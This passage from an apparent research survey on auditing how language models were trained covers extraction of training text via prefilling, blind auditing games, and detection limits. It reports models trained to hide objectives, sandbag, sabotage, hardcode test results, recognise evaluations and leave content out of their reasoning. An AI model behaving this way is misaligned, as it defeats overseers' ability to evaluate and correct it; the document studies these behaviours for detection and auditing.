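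The extracted text was still a good substitute for the original. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model trained on about 930,000 extracted examples performed about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the real data. The main exception was following precise instructions, where it scored 50% instead of 66%. Like the approximate recovery of data from weight differences, extraction shows an auditor what kind of data the developer used, even when it doesn't identify the dataset.

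The method also recovered reinforcement learning data. Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, trained with PPO from a Qwen 2.5 base model, wrote out some of its training questions word for word. Training made many of these questions more probable, in some cases raising the probability from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

This seems to conflict with what Tao and colleagues found, but Tao and colleagues applied the probability-based tests to the model's responses, while Barbero and colleagues measured the questions. Testing the questions may work better, though Barbero and colleagues could not explain why reinforcement learning makes them more probable. The training may have made all questions of that type more probable. To rule this out, an auditor would have to show that probability rose more for training questions than for similar questions that the developer had left out.

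### The document about Claude's character

Extraction is harder with closed models because the provider's software adds the chat markers. But in late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss extracted a long document about Claude's character from Claude Opus 4.5 using Anthropic's public interface.

*Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes Weiss's account of trying to extract Claude 4.5 Opus's system message, the instructions that a provider places before a conversation, on the day the model was released. Some replies included a section labeled "soul_overview". Models often invent such sections, so Weiss generated the reply 10 more times. The text was the same every time, apart from one missing parenthetical remark.

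Weiss then used prefilling, which lets a user write the start of the model's reply and have the model continue it. The resulting document was about 14,000 tokens long and described Claude's values in detail. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) quotes Weiss's reasons for thinking it came from training: "Too stable to be pure inference. Too lossy to be runtime injection." In other words, an invented text would have varied more, and a model copying from hidden instructions would have made fewer mistakes.

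The document's length makes this strong evidence by the standard of Zhang and colleagues, because a model is very unlikely to produce 14,000 tokens of a real document by chance. But the auditor has to know that the document is real, and repetition alone can't establish that. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model will repeat an invented text as faithfully as a memorized one.

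Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and wrote that "we did train Claude on it, including in SL" (supervised learning). She added that the extracted versions were mostly faithful but not perfectly accurate, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Confirms Claude 4.5 ‘Soul’ Text Came From Internal Training Guide*. In January 2026, Anthropic published the full text as Claude's constitution. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that it is over 35,000 tokens long.

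The extraction showed that Claude had learned the wording of the document, but not how Anthropic had used it. A developer could use such a document in several ways, and only some would teach the model to recite it:

| Use of the document | Would the model learn to recite it? |
|---|---|
| Training the model to predict the document's text | Probably, with enough repetition |
| Having another model write example conversations that follow it | Only the passages that the examples quote |
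| Giving it to an AI judge that scores responses | Probably not, because the model never trains on the text |

Askell said the document was used in supervised learning, but did not say whether an AI judge also used it. Weiss could not tell when the model had learned the text. When someone claimed that the base model had not been trained on it, Weiss pointed out that users cannot check this because the public interface only gives them access to the post-trained model.

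A failed extraction would have been just as hard to interpret. The original Constitutional AI method never trained the model to reproduce its written principles, so a model trained that way might follow them closely without being able to recite them.

A model can also memorize a document that has little effect on its behavior. To measure the effect, an auditor would need checkpoints from before and after training on the document, along with questions for which the document's recommendation differs from what the earlier checkpoint would have done.

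## How well auditors do when the answer is known

Weiss's extraction of Claude's character document became much more convincing once an Anthropic employee confirmed that the document was real. Auditors seldom get such confirmation, so it is hard to know how often their methods work. Blind auditing exercises solve this problem by using models whose hidden properties are known to the organizers. A red team trains a model to have a hidden property, a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the property is, and the organizers compare the blue team's conclusions with the truth.

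### The hidden-objectives exercise

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known exercise, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, even by exploiting their flaws. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the model first learned from synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then trained it to exploit the biases and hide its objective.

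One of the supposed biases is that reward models give very low scores to answers that say a model's behavior might reflect flaws in RLHF, so a model that seeks high scores has a reason to keep its objective secret. The researchers also left a few biases out of the later training. If the model exploits these too, it has learned something more general than a set of specific habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. Some clues came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features as a crosscoder does, but for a single model. The teams looked at which features were active and what they represented.

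Unusual prompts also produced clues. In user persona sampling, where the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases. In third-person sampling, where the model continues a text about an assistant that is behaving strangely, 11.4% did. An auditor who drew 40 samples would have a 38% chance of at least one clue with the first method and a 99% chance with the second.

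Neither kind of evidence is sure to carry over to other models. In the replication, which used Llama 3.3 70B, both kinds of prompt revealed the objective before the researchers trained the model not to confess, but almost never did afterward. The original sparse autoencoder was trained on the target model's own training documents, which an outsider would rarely have. The replication used a standard one and still found a feature that was active when the model exploited various biases, for example by recommending films or telling users to vote. But in the original Llama model, this feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text. The researchers did not run a blind exercise, so they don't know whether the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

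### Automated investigators

Human teams are expensive, and each can attempt an exercise only once. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) repeated the hidden-objectives exercise with an AI agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often stuck to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

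Both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to the agents' success. An outside auditor without the training data should therefore expect a lower success rate. The 42% may also be too high because Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same exercise.

Anthropic built two other agents for narrower tasks. One designed tests for a behavior a researcher specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations to look for unspecified problems and found seven of ten planted behaviors, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

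### AuditBench

A single target model can't show which tools work in general. AuditBench has 56, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, which cover 14 hidden behaviors. One model subtly favors Russia's geopolitical interests, for example, and another becomes steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways:

- **Demonstrations.** The model trained on 3,000 conversations that showed the behavior, plus 3,000 ordinary ones.
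- **Documents.** The model trained on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which it had shown the behavior.

They then trained every model not to confess, using either SFT or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference optimization that learns from individual examples labeled good or bad instead of from pairs. Each of the 14 behaviors was planted in two ways and concealed in two ways, for a total of 56 models.

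The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times per condition:

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
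| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

These rates are based on lenient scoring. The agent made ten guesses per run, and one correct guess counted as success. A real auditor would have to check all ten, and if only one guess was right in each successful run, about 94% of guesses were wrong even with the best tool.

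Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and SFT, but 22.2% on those trained with demonstrations and KTO. With text completion, in which the model continues plain text without chat markers, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models. Those models had learned from plain documents, so they probably wrote similar ones when prompted this way. An auditor might therefore learn something about the format of the training data from which tool works best.

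### Why a good tool may not help

Some tools produced useful evidence but didn't improve the agent's success rate. AuditBench calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three reasons for it. The first is that agents underused their tools. When text completion was available without the helper model, agents didn't use it at all in two-thirds of runs.

Some tools also distracted the agent. Models steered toward honesty often claimed to have problems they didn't, and the agent followed these false leads. Even good evidence did not always lead the agent to the right explanation. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding instead of testing for the cheat.

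Interpretability tools did help in some cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this behavior in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But text completion and prefilling with a helper model each succeeded in 15, without access to the model's internals. Anthropic also tested whether agents could judge if a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior, and none of the agents with interpretability tools did better than one that saw only the transcript.

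### Newer methods on the same models

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach of Goel and colleagues, in which an added LoRA adapter makes a fine-tuned model describe what it learned. It uses larger models and more varied behaviors, and adds a DPO stage that favors accurate descriptions over invented ones. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool in the paper's comparison. The advantage may be smaller, since AuditBench reports 58.0% for text completion with a helper model.

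The adapter also helped the replicated hidden-objectives model describe itself. The model reported 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter and two without it, but its answers never mentioned the objective that connected the biases, which was to get high scores from reward models.

False reports are a serious problem for this method. The adapter described some form of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, in 33.0% of responses when applied to models that sandbag and in 15.8% when applied to models that had other hidden behaviors but did not sandbag. A single report of sandbagging therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 2, which would raise the estimated probability that a model sandbags from 10% to about 19%.

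Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, try to avoid a model's concealment by training a student on its answers:

1. Ask the suspect model ordinary questions and record its answers, including the probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens at each step.
2. Train a copy of the original Llama model to match them.
3. Question the copy at several points during its training and keep the most revealing checkpoint.

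The test used 14 AuditBench models that had learned their behavior from documents and their concealment through SFT. When asked directly about hidden goals, the suspect models confessed in about 22% of responses and the students in 65%. The students seemed to learn the behavior faster than they learned to hide it. An AI auditor shown three of a model's answers identified at least the topic of the behavior 78% of the time for students and 38% for suspects.

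The researchers also trained a student on the answers of a model with no planted behavior. For 12 of the 14 behaviors, the student falsely confessed in at most 1.5% of responses at any checkpoint. For the other two, self-promotion and seeking emotional attachment, the rate reached 16.5%. The untrained Llama model already made some of these false confessions when pressed to name a goal, so an auditor needs a separate baseline for each behavior.

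Distillation helped much less when the student was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, or when the suspect had learned concealment through KTO. The method is therefore useful only to auditors who have the suspect's token probabilities and a model with the same pretrained base.

### Exercises with innocent models

AuditBench can't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behavior in a model that has none, because all 56 models have a planted behavior and the agent starts from the premise that there is one to find. Some other exercises include models without the hidden property.

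In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether a blue team of auditors could detect sandbagging models. In the final game, the blue team received five models, two of which sandbagged. The red team gave the three innocent models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead the blue team without affecting test scores. To win, the blue team had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each innocent model at most 50%, and give understandable evidence for every accusation.

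After 160 person-hours without training the models, the blue team classified one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly classified the other three models as sandbaggers. In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, the same score it would have gotten by calling every model a sandbagger without investigating.

Training each sandbagger on one correct demonstration of a test question restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an auditor could not treat improvement as proof.

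A later Anthropic exercise went much better, though the models had no training in concealment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor examined five versions of a Claude model, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test transcripts. The auditor then classified all five models correctly within two hours, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by random guessing.

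The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it averaged over thousands of conversations, many with milder misbehavior. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

These two exercises included only five innocent models, too few to establish a false positive rate. The second exercise produced no false accusations against its two innocent models, but the false positive rate could still be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level.

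Auditors may struggle even when they know that one model in a pair has a problem. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), a blue team tried to identify the misaligned model in each pair and relied on hints about the inputs that triggered the unwanted behavior.

### Planted behaviors and real ones

Researchers plant behaviors in models so that they know what an auditor should find. But a planted behavior may be easier to find than one that emerges during ordinary post-training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with 61 small models based on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They planted three harmless behaviors, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. For each behavior, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often.

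One method was designed to be more realistic. The researchers repeated OLMo's own DPO stage, with some of the preference data changed to favor the planted behavior. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret. Distillation into a different base model had a similar effect:

| Models | Correct identifications using an activation oracle |
|---|---|
| All models with directly planted behaviors | 41.1% |
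| Models from the altered OLMo-style DPO stage | 10.8% |
| Students distilled from models with planted behaviors | 16.3% |
| Students whose teachers learned through DPO | 5.6% |

Prasanna and colleagues found that distillation exposed hidden behaviors, but their student models shared the suspect model's base and answered direct questions. Szablewski and colleagues used student models with a different base, and the investigator had to interpret activations from unrelated text.

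Narrow training data explains only some of the variation. Minder and colleagues found that adding unrelated data made traces of training much weaker. Szablewski and colleagues made eight comparisons between models that showed the trained behavior equally strongly. Adding unrelated data made the behavior harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the results may differ for larger ones.

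Researchers often publish too little to show how natural their planted models are. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that such a model should reliably show its planted behavior, keep its general abilities, and have normal-looking outputs and activations in other situations. By its count, the hidden-objectives paper reports only one of five measurements related to these criteria, the rate of the planted behavior.

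The designers of these exercises acknowledge most of these problems. AuditBench acknowledges that narrow fine-tuning may make its models easier to audit. It recommends testing each tool on many training setups, since nobody knows which one best resembles future models. Anthropic makes a similar concession about its agents, but it has also used them on models without planted behaviors. Its conversation agent found patterns in Claude 4 that the company later described publicly. These findings show that the agent is useful, but they don't show how much it missed.

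Direct training can also make a test audit harder than a real one. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained to underperform doesn't need to plan this in its written reasoning, where an auditor might notice it. But such a model may recover its abilities more easily than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goal.

Researchers also disagree on the more basic question of whether scores are the right way to measure progress. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) argues for measurable improvement. In a comment on the post, the researcher Richard Ngo objects that great science comes from new concepts, which can't be compared numerically with old ones. One risk for auditing is that a tool could score well by finding the kinds of problem its designers had already thought of.

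### Asking auditors to name the training method

In all these exercises, auditors had to identify a model's behavior or goals. Several exercises varied the training method, but none scored the auditors on identifying it. AuditBench's agent could succeed without knowing whether a model had been trained on conversations or documents, and the auditor in the Anthropic sabotage exercise only had to say which models were saboteurs. No published blind exercise appears to have required auditors to identify the post-training procedure.

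The closest research trains predictors on large collections of networks with known training histories, called model zoos, to infer training settings from weights. *Hyper-Representations* (2021) reports good predictions of such settings, and *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) provides a more varied collection for similar work. An auditor of a commercial language model would have few comparable examples to learn from, and would want to know the source of the judgments as well as numerical settings.

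Szablewski and colleagues' models would be a good starting point for an exercise in identifying training methods, because each behavior appears at similar strength under all seven methods. Organizers could give an auditor 21 models, one for each combination of behavior and method, and ask which method produced each. An auditor who guessed independently for each model would get about three right, and seven or more right only about 2% of the time.

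The organizers would have to remove other clues to the method. *WildTrace*, for example, trained Olmo 3 models with SFT, DPO and GRPO, but its learning rate for SFT was 80 times that for the other two. An auditor could probably recognize the SFT model from the size of its weight changes without learning anything specific to the algorithm. Varying the learning rate and the amount and source of data within each method would make such shortcuts less useful.

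The exercise should also include methods that aren't on the auditor's list and allow "none of these" as an answer. Otherwise, an auditor could score well by choosing the closest match, but would then misidentify any developer's method missing from the list. Asking for probabilities instead of a single answer would show whether the auditor recognizes such cases.

To test claims about oversight, the organizers would need models that differ only in the source of their training judgments, such as debates or an ordinary preference model. They should also include some models that were trained with debate in name only. An auditor who could distinguish DPO from GRPO might still fail this test, because both algorithms can use judgments from either source.

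## Why different training histories can leave similar models

Auditors may fail to tell a debate-trained model from one trained on an ordinary preference model's scores because their tools are poor, or because the two kinds of model are too alike for any tool to separate. Statisticians have a measure of similarity that limits how well any possible test can distinguish them.

### A limit on every test

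Training involves chance, such as the random order of the data, so one procedure can produce many different final models. Let P be the distribution of models that a nominal application of debate would produce, and Q the distribution for a genuine one. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets of models A

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same model.

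Suppose A is the set of models that a test flags. P(A) is then the share of nominal cases that the test catches (its true positive rate), and Q(A) is its false positive rate. The gap between these rates can't be larger than the largest gap over all sets, so

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV(P, Q)

At a distance of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 5%, a test can detect at most 25% of nominal cases. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then at most 5, so a flag can raise an initial estimate of 10% to at most 36%.

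*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) describes the same limit for software that detects AI-written text. A standard result, which *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) uses for a problem about networks, is that the smallest possible sum of a test's miss rate and false positive rate is exactly 1 − TV, or 0.8 in this example. Some test therefore reaches the limit, though perhaps at a different false positive rate, and possibly nobody knows how to build that test.

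A small distance limits how often a test succeeds, but a rare success can still be convincing. If 20% of nominal runs leave a mark that genuine runs never leave, and the rest look exactly like genuine runs, the distance is 0.2. A test for that mark detects only 20% of nominal runs but never flags a genuine one.

Querying a model can't reveal more than its full weights do. Anyone who holds the weights can generate the outputs, so every test on outputs is also a test on weights and has the same limit. More queries don't remove this limit, because they only measure the same model more precisely. Reliable text detection takes on the order of 1/TV² independent samples, where TV is the total variation distance between the two text distributions. At a distance of 0.2, that is 25 times some constant. For an auditor, each independent sample would be a separately trained model.

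### How far apart two procedures might be

An auditor can't calculate the distance for real training procedures, but can sometimes establish a minimum for it. If a test flags 60% of nominal models and 10% of genuine ones, the distance must be at least 0.5. A test that fails to separate the two groups doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better test may exist.

The rate at which two judges disagree can put an upper limit on the distance between the distributions of models trained on their labels. Suppose the judges label the same randomly chosen pairs of responses and disagree on one pair in 1,000. With 200 pairs, there is an 82% chance that they agree on all of them. When they do, identical training on either set of labels produces the same distribution of models, so the distance is at most 0.18. With 10,000 pairs, the chance of complete agreement is about 1 in 22,000, and this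 argument barely limits the distance.

Post-training often uses tens of thousands of comparisons, so two training histories are probably rarely impossible to tell apart in the strict sense. Small differences can also add up across a large model. If genuine and nominal training differ by 0.1 standard deviations on one normally distributed measurement, a test's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by only 4 percentage points. With 1,000 such independent measurements, the gap can reach 89 points. But the auditor would have to know which way each measurement shifts, and learning this takes reference models of both kinds. In practice, auditors are more often limited by a lack of reference models than by a lack of information in the weights.

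The problem is harder because genuine methods vary. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* points out that earlier work assumed a single, known distribution for human writing, although students write in many ways. Developers could likewise run genuine debates with different judges, base models and rules. If an auditor wants a false positive rate of at most 5% for every genuine version, the one that most resembles nominal debate limits how reliably the auditor can detect nominal debate.

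### Different data, nearly the same weights

Even a full series of checkpoints may not establish which data a developer used. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed why in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They studied unlearning, in which a developer removes the influence of particular data from a model, for example after a person withdraws consent.

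Each training step averages the updates from a small batch of examples. Suppose a model has one weight, and two examples would change it by 2 and 4. Two other examples would change it by 1 and 5. Both pairs average 3, so either batch leads to the same next checkpoint.

Exact matches are much harder to find when a model has many weights, but averages over large batches vary little. Thudi and colleagues use this inequality:

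chance that a batch's update is at least ε from the mean ≤ σ² / (b × ε²)

Here σ² is the variance of a single example's update, summed over all the weights, and b is the batch size. If σ² is 1, ε is 0.1 and b is 1,000, the chance is at most 10%. Two independent batches then both fall within 0.1 of the mean, and so within 0.2 of each other, at least 81% of the time.

Thudi and colleagues call two datasets forgeable if a developer can take the training record for one, swap in data from the other, leave the checkpoints unchanged, and still pass inspection. The inspector recomputes each training step and accepts it if the result is close enough to the recorded checkpoint. In outline, the researchers chose an example to leave out, then searched random batches without it for the batch whose update best matched the record.

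They tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, the recomputed weights differed from the recorded ones by about 0.000001. When the replacements came from only 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the data, the error stayed below 0.0001. They also proved that a developer with unlimited fresh data and a free choice of batch size can extend almost any dataset into one that can be forged from a completely separate dataset, to within any tolerance above zero.

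They concluded that neither weights nor checkpoints can prove that a developer left an example out, so an inspector has to verify how the developer ran the training. However, their experiment replaced images of digits with other images of digits, so it does not show that very different data, such as debate verdicts and news articles, would lead to nearly the same weights.

### Objections to forgeability

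Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) later argued in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that inspectors could catch most forgeries. They compared forging errors with the small errors that appear when someone honestly repeats a training step, using four models with 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters.

| Examples replaced | Number format | Forging error compared with the largest honest error |
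|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 32-bit or float16 | At least 10,000 times as large |
| Whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times as large |
| One in a batch of 100 | bfloat16 | Between equal and 10 times as large, at its closest |

Replacing one example worked best when the model had already learned it, because the example then had little effect on the update. A developer can therefore most easily deny using data at the training steps where it had the least effect on the model.

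Setting the tolerance is also difficult. When Suliman and colleagues repeated a step on the same kind of graphics card, the error for one model was about 0.00000001. With settings that make computation repeatable, the error was zero on the same kind of card but about 0.000001 on a different kind. An inspector who set the tolerance using only one kind of card could reject an honest record made on another.

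*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other data could have produced a given training step exactly. An inspector can check these conditions efficiently, and they held at every checkpoint sampled. Suliman and colleagues accept that exact forgery is impossible with existing methods, but they think always requiring zero error is unrealistic because inspectors often lack the original hardware.

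Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how much of all possible data could forge a given update. Under certain assumptions, this share shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^((d − r) / 2)

where ε is the tolerance, d is the number of values in each example, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, halving the tolerance shrinks the share by a factor of about 10¹⁵. A forger would need very unusual data, which an inspector might notice. This doesn't rule out a deliberate search, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds specific defenses against two published forging methods to a system for verifying unlearning.

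All these objections concern an inspector who has the checkpoints and the claimed data for each step. They don't help an auditor who has only the final weights and can't repeat any of the training.

Even a perfect training record would not show where the judgments came from, because training uses only the labels. A developer could claim that a debate produced a label when an ordinary preference model had chosen it. An inspector who repeated the training step would still get exactly the recorded checkpoint, so the developer would not need to forge a gradient.

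### Ordinary reasons for similarity

Models can also end up alike when nobody is hiding anything. Many developers start from the same base model, and reinforcement learning often changes its weights only slightly. Qi and colleagues measured changes of 0.1–0.5% of the base model's norm in four models. Two models that are each within 0.5% of a shared base are within 1% of each other, whatever judgments their developers used in training, so an auditor who compares only overall distance will find little to distinguish them.

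Public datasets can also make models with different training histories similar. If two developers use the same published examples for SFT but different judges afterward, tests for particular training data will find those examples in both models. Both models may also pick up habits from the people or models that wrote the examples, and an auditor could wrongly attribute these habits to one developer's judge.

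Distillation can pass the effects of an oversight method to a model that was never trained with it. If one developer trains a model with debate and another uses SFT to train a second model on its answers, the second model may reproduce the careful reasoning that debate rewarded. This debate-like reasoning alone would not reveal the connection between the models, but methods for tracing a model's teacher might.

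The difference between debate training and distillation matters for safety arguments that rely on debate. In debate training, a critic looks for errors in whatever the model writes, including new mistakes that appear as the model improves. A student distilled from the debate-trained model learns only from the answers its developer collected. If those answers don't cover an unusual situation, nothing in the student's training has penalized bad answers there, even if its ordinary answers look just like the teacher's.

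Later training can remove the effects of an earlier method. Suppose debate training raises the log-odds that a model admits an error by 1, and a later stage meant to make it sound confident lowers them by 0.9. The remaining increase of 0.1 would raise the chance of an admission from 30% to only 32%. An auditor could easily conclude that the developer never used debate.

That conclusion would be wrong about the history, although it would accurately describe the final model, in which the debates have little remaining influence. A checkpoint saved just after the debate stage would help distinguish the two possibilities because it would show the original increase. An auditor without such a checkpoint should report only that the method's expected effects are missing.

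### Which evidence survives changes to a model

Further training, compression and merging can each weaken the evidence in a model. In merging, a developer combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. Studies described in earlier sections suggest that signs of ancestry survive such changes much better than signs of what a model learned:

| Evidence | Change to the model | What remained |
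|---|---|---|
| Matching hidden units (Zhu and colleagues) | Further training, in one case on 750 billion tokens | The test linked all 69 related pairs |
| Matching hidden units (Zhu and colleagues) | Pruning from 8 billion to 3 billion parameters | The test still matched the smaller model's blocks to the larger one's |
| Order of the pretraining data (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Strong evidence in all but six of more than 40 models |
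| Activation traces of false facts (Minder and colleagues) | Adding an equal amount of ordinary data | At best, the general subject |
| Planted behavior, identified by an activation oracle (Szablewski and colleagues) | Distillation into a different base model | 16.3% correct, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models |

The last two rows compare models trained differently from the start, so they don't measure how much the evidence of a finished model's training fades.

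The effect of a simple merge is easy to calculate. If two models share a base and a developer averages their weights, then

W_merged − W_base = ½ × (change in model A) + ½ × (change in model B)

The merged model keeps its ancestry, but each model's training contributes at half strength. Merging also makes the weight changes less sparse. If each model left 70% of its weights unchanged, and the unchanged positions were unrelated, only 49% would be unchanged in both.

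Compression hides small weight changes by rounding. Suppose a group of weights ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 and a developer stores each weight as one of 16 evenly spaced values, about 0.013 apart. If training moved a weight by 0.0003, the stored value would change only about 2% of the time. Rounding should have much less effect on larger properties, such as which hidden units in two models correspond to each other.

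Even if traces of training survive, a developer who wants to deceive may add false ones. For example, a developer who applied debate in name only would want to add the signature of real debate training. Habits visible in the outputs, such as answer length, confidence and willingness to criticize one's own reasoning, are the easiest to imitate because a developer can measure them as easily as an auditor can. A model could also learn to recite written principles that no judge ever used.

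Evidence based on someone else's random choice, such as a planted number, is harder to imitate, but it usually shows only that the developer used certain data. Evidence about the source of the judgments is mostly behavioral, so it is less durable and easier to fake than evidence of ancestry.

### Models that recognize tests

Behavioral evidence can also mislead when the developer isn't deceiving anyone. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so a habit left by its training can appear in ordinary use but not in the audit.

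The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This figure doesn't show how much the model's behavior changed, because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. The figure would also mean less if the model considered the same possibility during ordinary work.

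Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and an AI judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

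A small experiment measured the change directly. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark:

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

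peralice calls the results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work, and the comparison covers only one task. Still, they show how test awareness could mislead an auditor who compares two versions of a model. With the line, the newer version took the shortcut 46 percentage points less often. Without it, the difference was only 23 points. An auditor who used the labeled version of the task would have credited the newer model's training with twice as large an improvement.

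The line also makes a clean result much less informative. An auditor would have less than a 2% chance of seeing no shortcuts in 10 runs if the shortcut rate were 34%, but a 48% chance if it were 7%.

Reading the model's reasoning can reveal some of this awareness, but this check is becoming less reliable. As 凤凰网 reports, AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that a Mythos model recognized tests and adjusted its behavior without mentioning this in its reasoning, and that researchers noticed only by examining its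 internal activity.

Test awareness can't affect comparisons that use only the weights, such as matching hidden units, because they don't involve running the model. It can affect activations and token probabilities, since both depend on the prompt. An auditor can reduce the problem by using prompts from ordinary customer conversations and by repeating some of them with a statement that they are a test. If the answers change, the auditor has measured part of the effect. If they don't, the possibility of a test may not affect the model's answers, or the model may have treated both versions as tests.

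## Telling a genuinely applied oversight method from a nominal one

A developer that says it trained a model with debate is making four claims:

1. It ran the debates.
2. The verdicts entered the reward.
3. The verdicts sometimes differed from what a cheaper judge would have said.
4. Those differences changed the model.

If any of these claims is false, the debates made no difference to the model. An auditor with only the weights and outputs can directly observe only the change in the model. If the model favors answers that debate would reward and a cheaper judge would not, the developer probably ran debates and used the verdicts. If the model shows no such preference, the auditor can't tell which claim is false, because a developer that held no debates would produce the same model as one that held thousands, all ending in the cheaper judge's verdict.

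Debates can easily add little to a cheaper judge's verdicts. Elasky and colleagues found that in the three pairs of models where debate helped, stopping after the critic's opening statement changed the judge's verdict in only 1–6% of cases. A better judge can also replace much of the debate. On programming problems, they scored verdicts from 0 to 1, counting errors on right and wrong answers equally:

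| Judge | Sees only the answer | Sees a full debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, simpler instructions | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Rewriting the instructions closed almost half the gap, and using a larger judge closed most of it. An auditor therefore has less to detect when the ordinary judge is better.

You can also tell little from a model's accuracy about where its training labels came from. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used a different kind of debate, in which several models discuss a question and then vote. For nearly all the models and training methods tested, training on labels from these votes worked at least as well as training on the true answers.

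### What five methods should leave behind

For each oversight method, the table lists the sign it should leave, the easiest way to produce that sign without the method, and what an auditor would need to tell the two cases apart.

| Method | Expected sign | Cheapest substitute | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback under written principles | The model follows unusual rules from the principles, even in new situations | Fine-tuning on documents about the principles | The principles, and checkpoints from before and after the AI judge scored responses |
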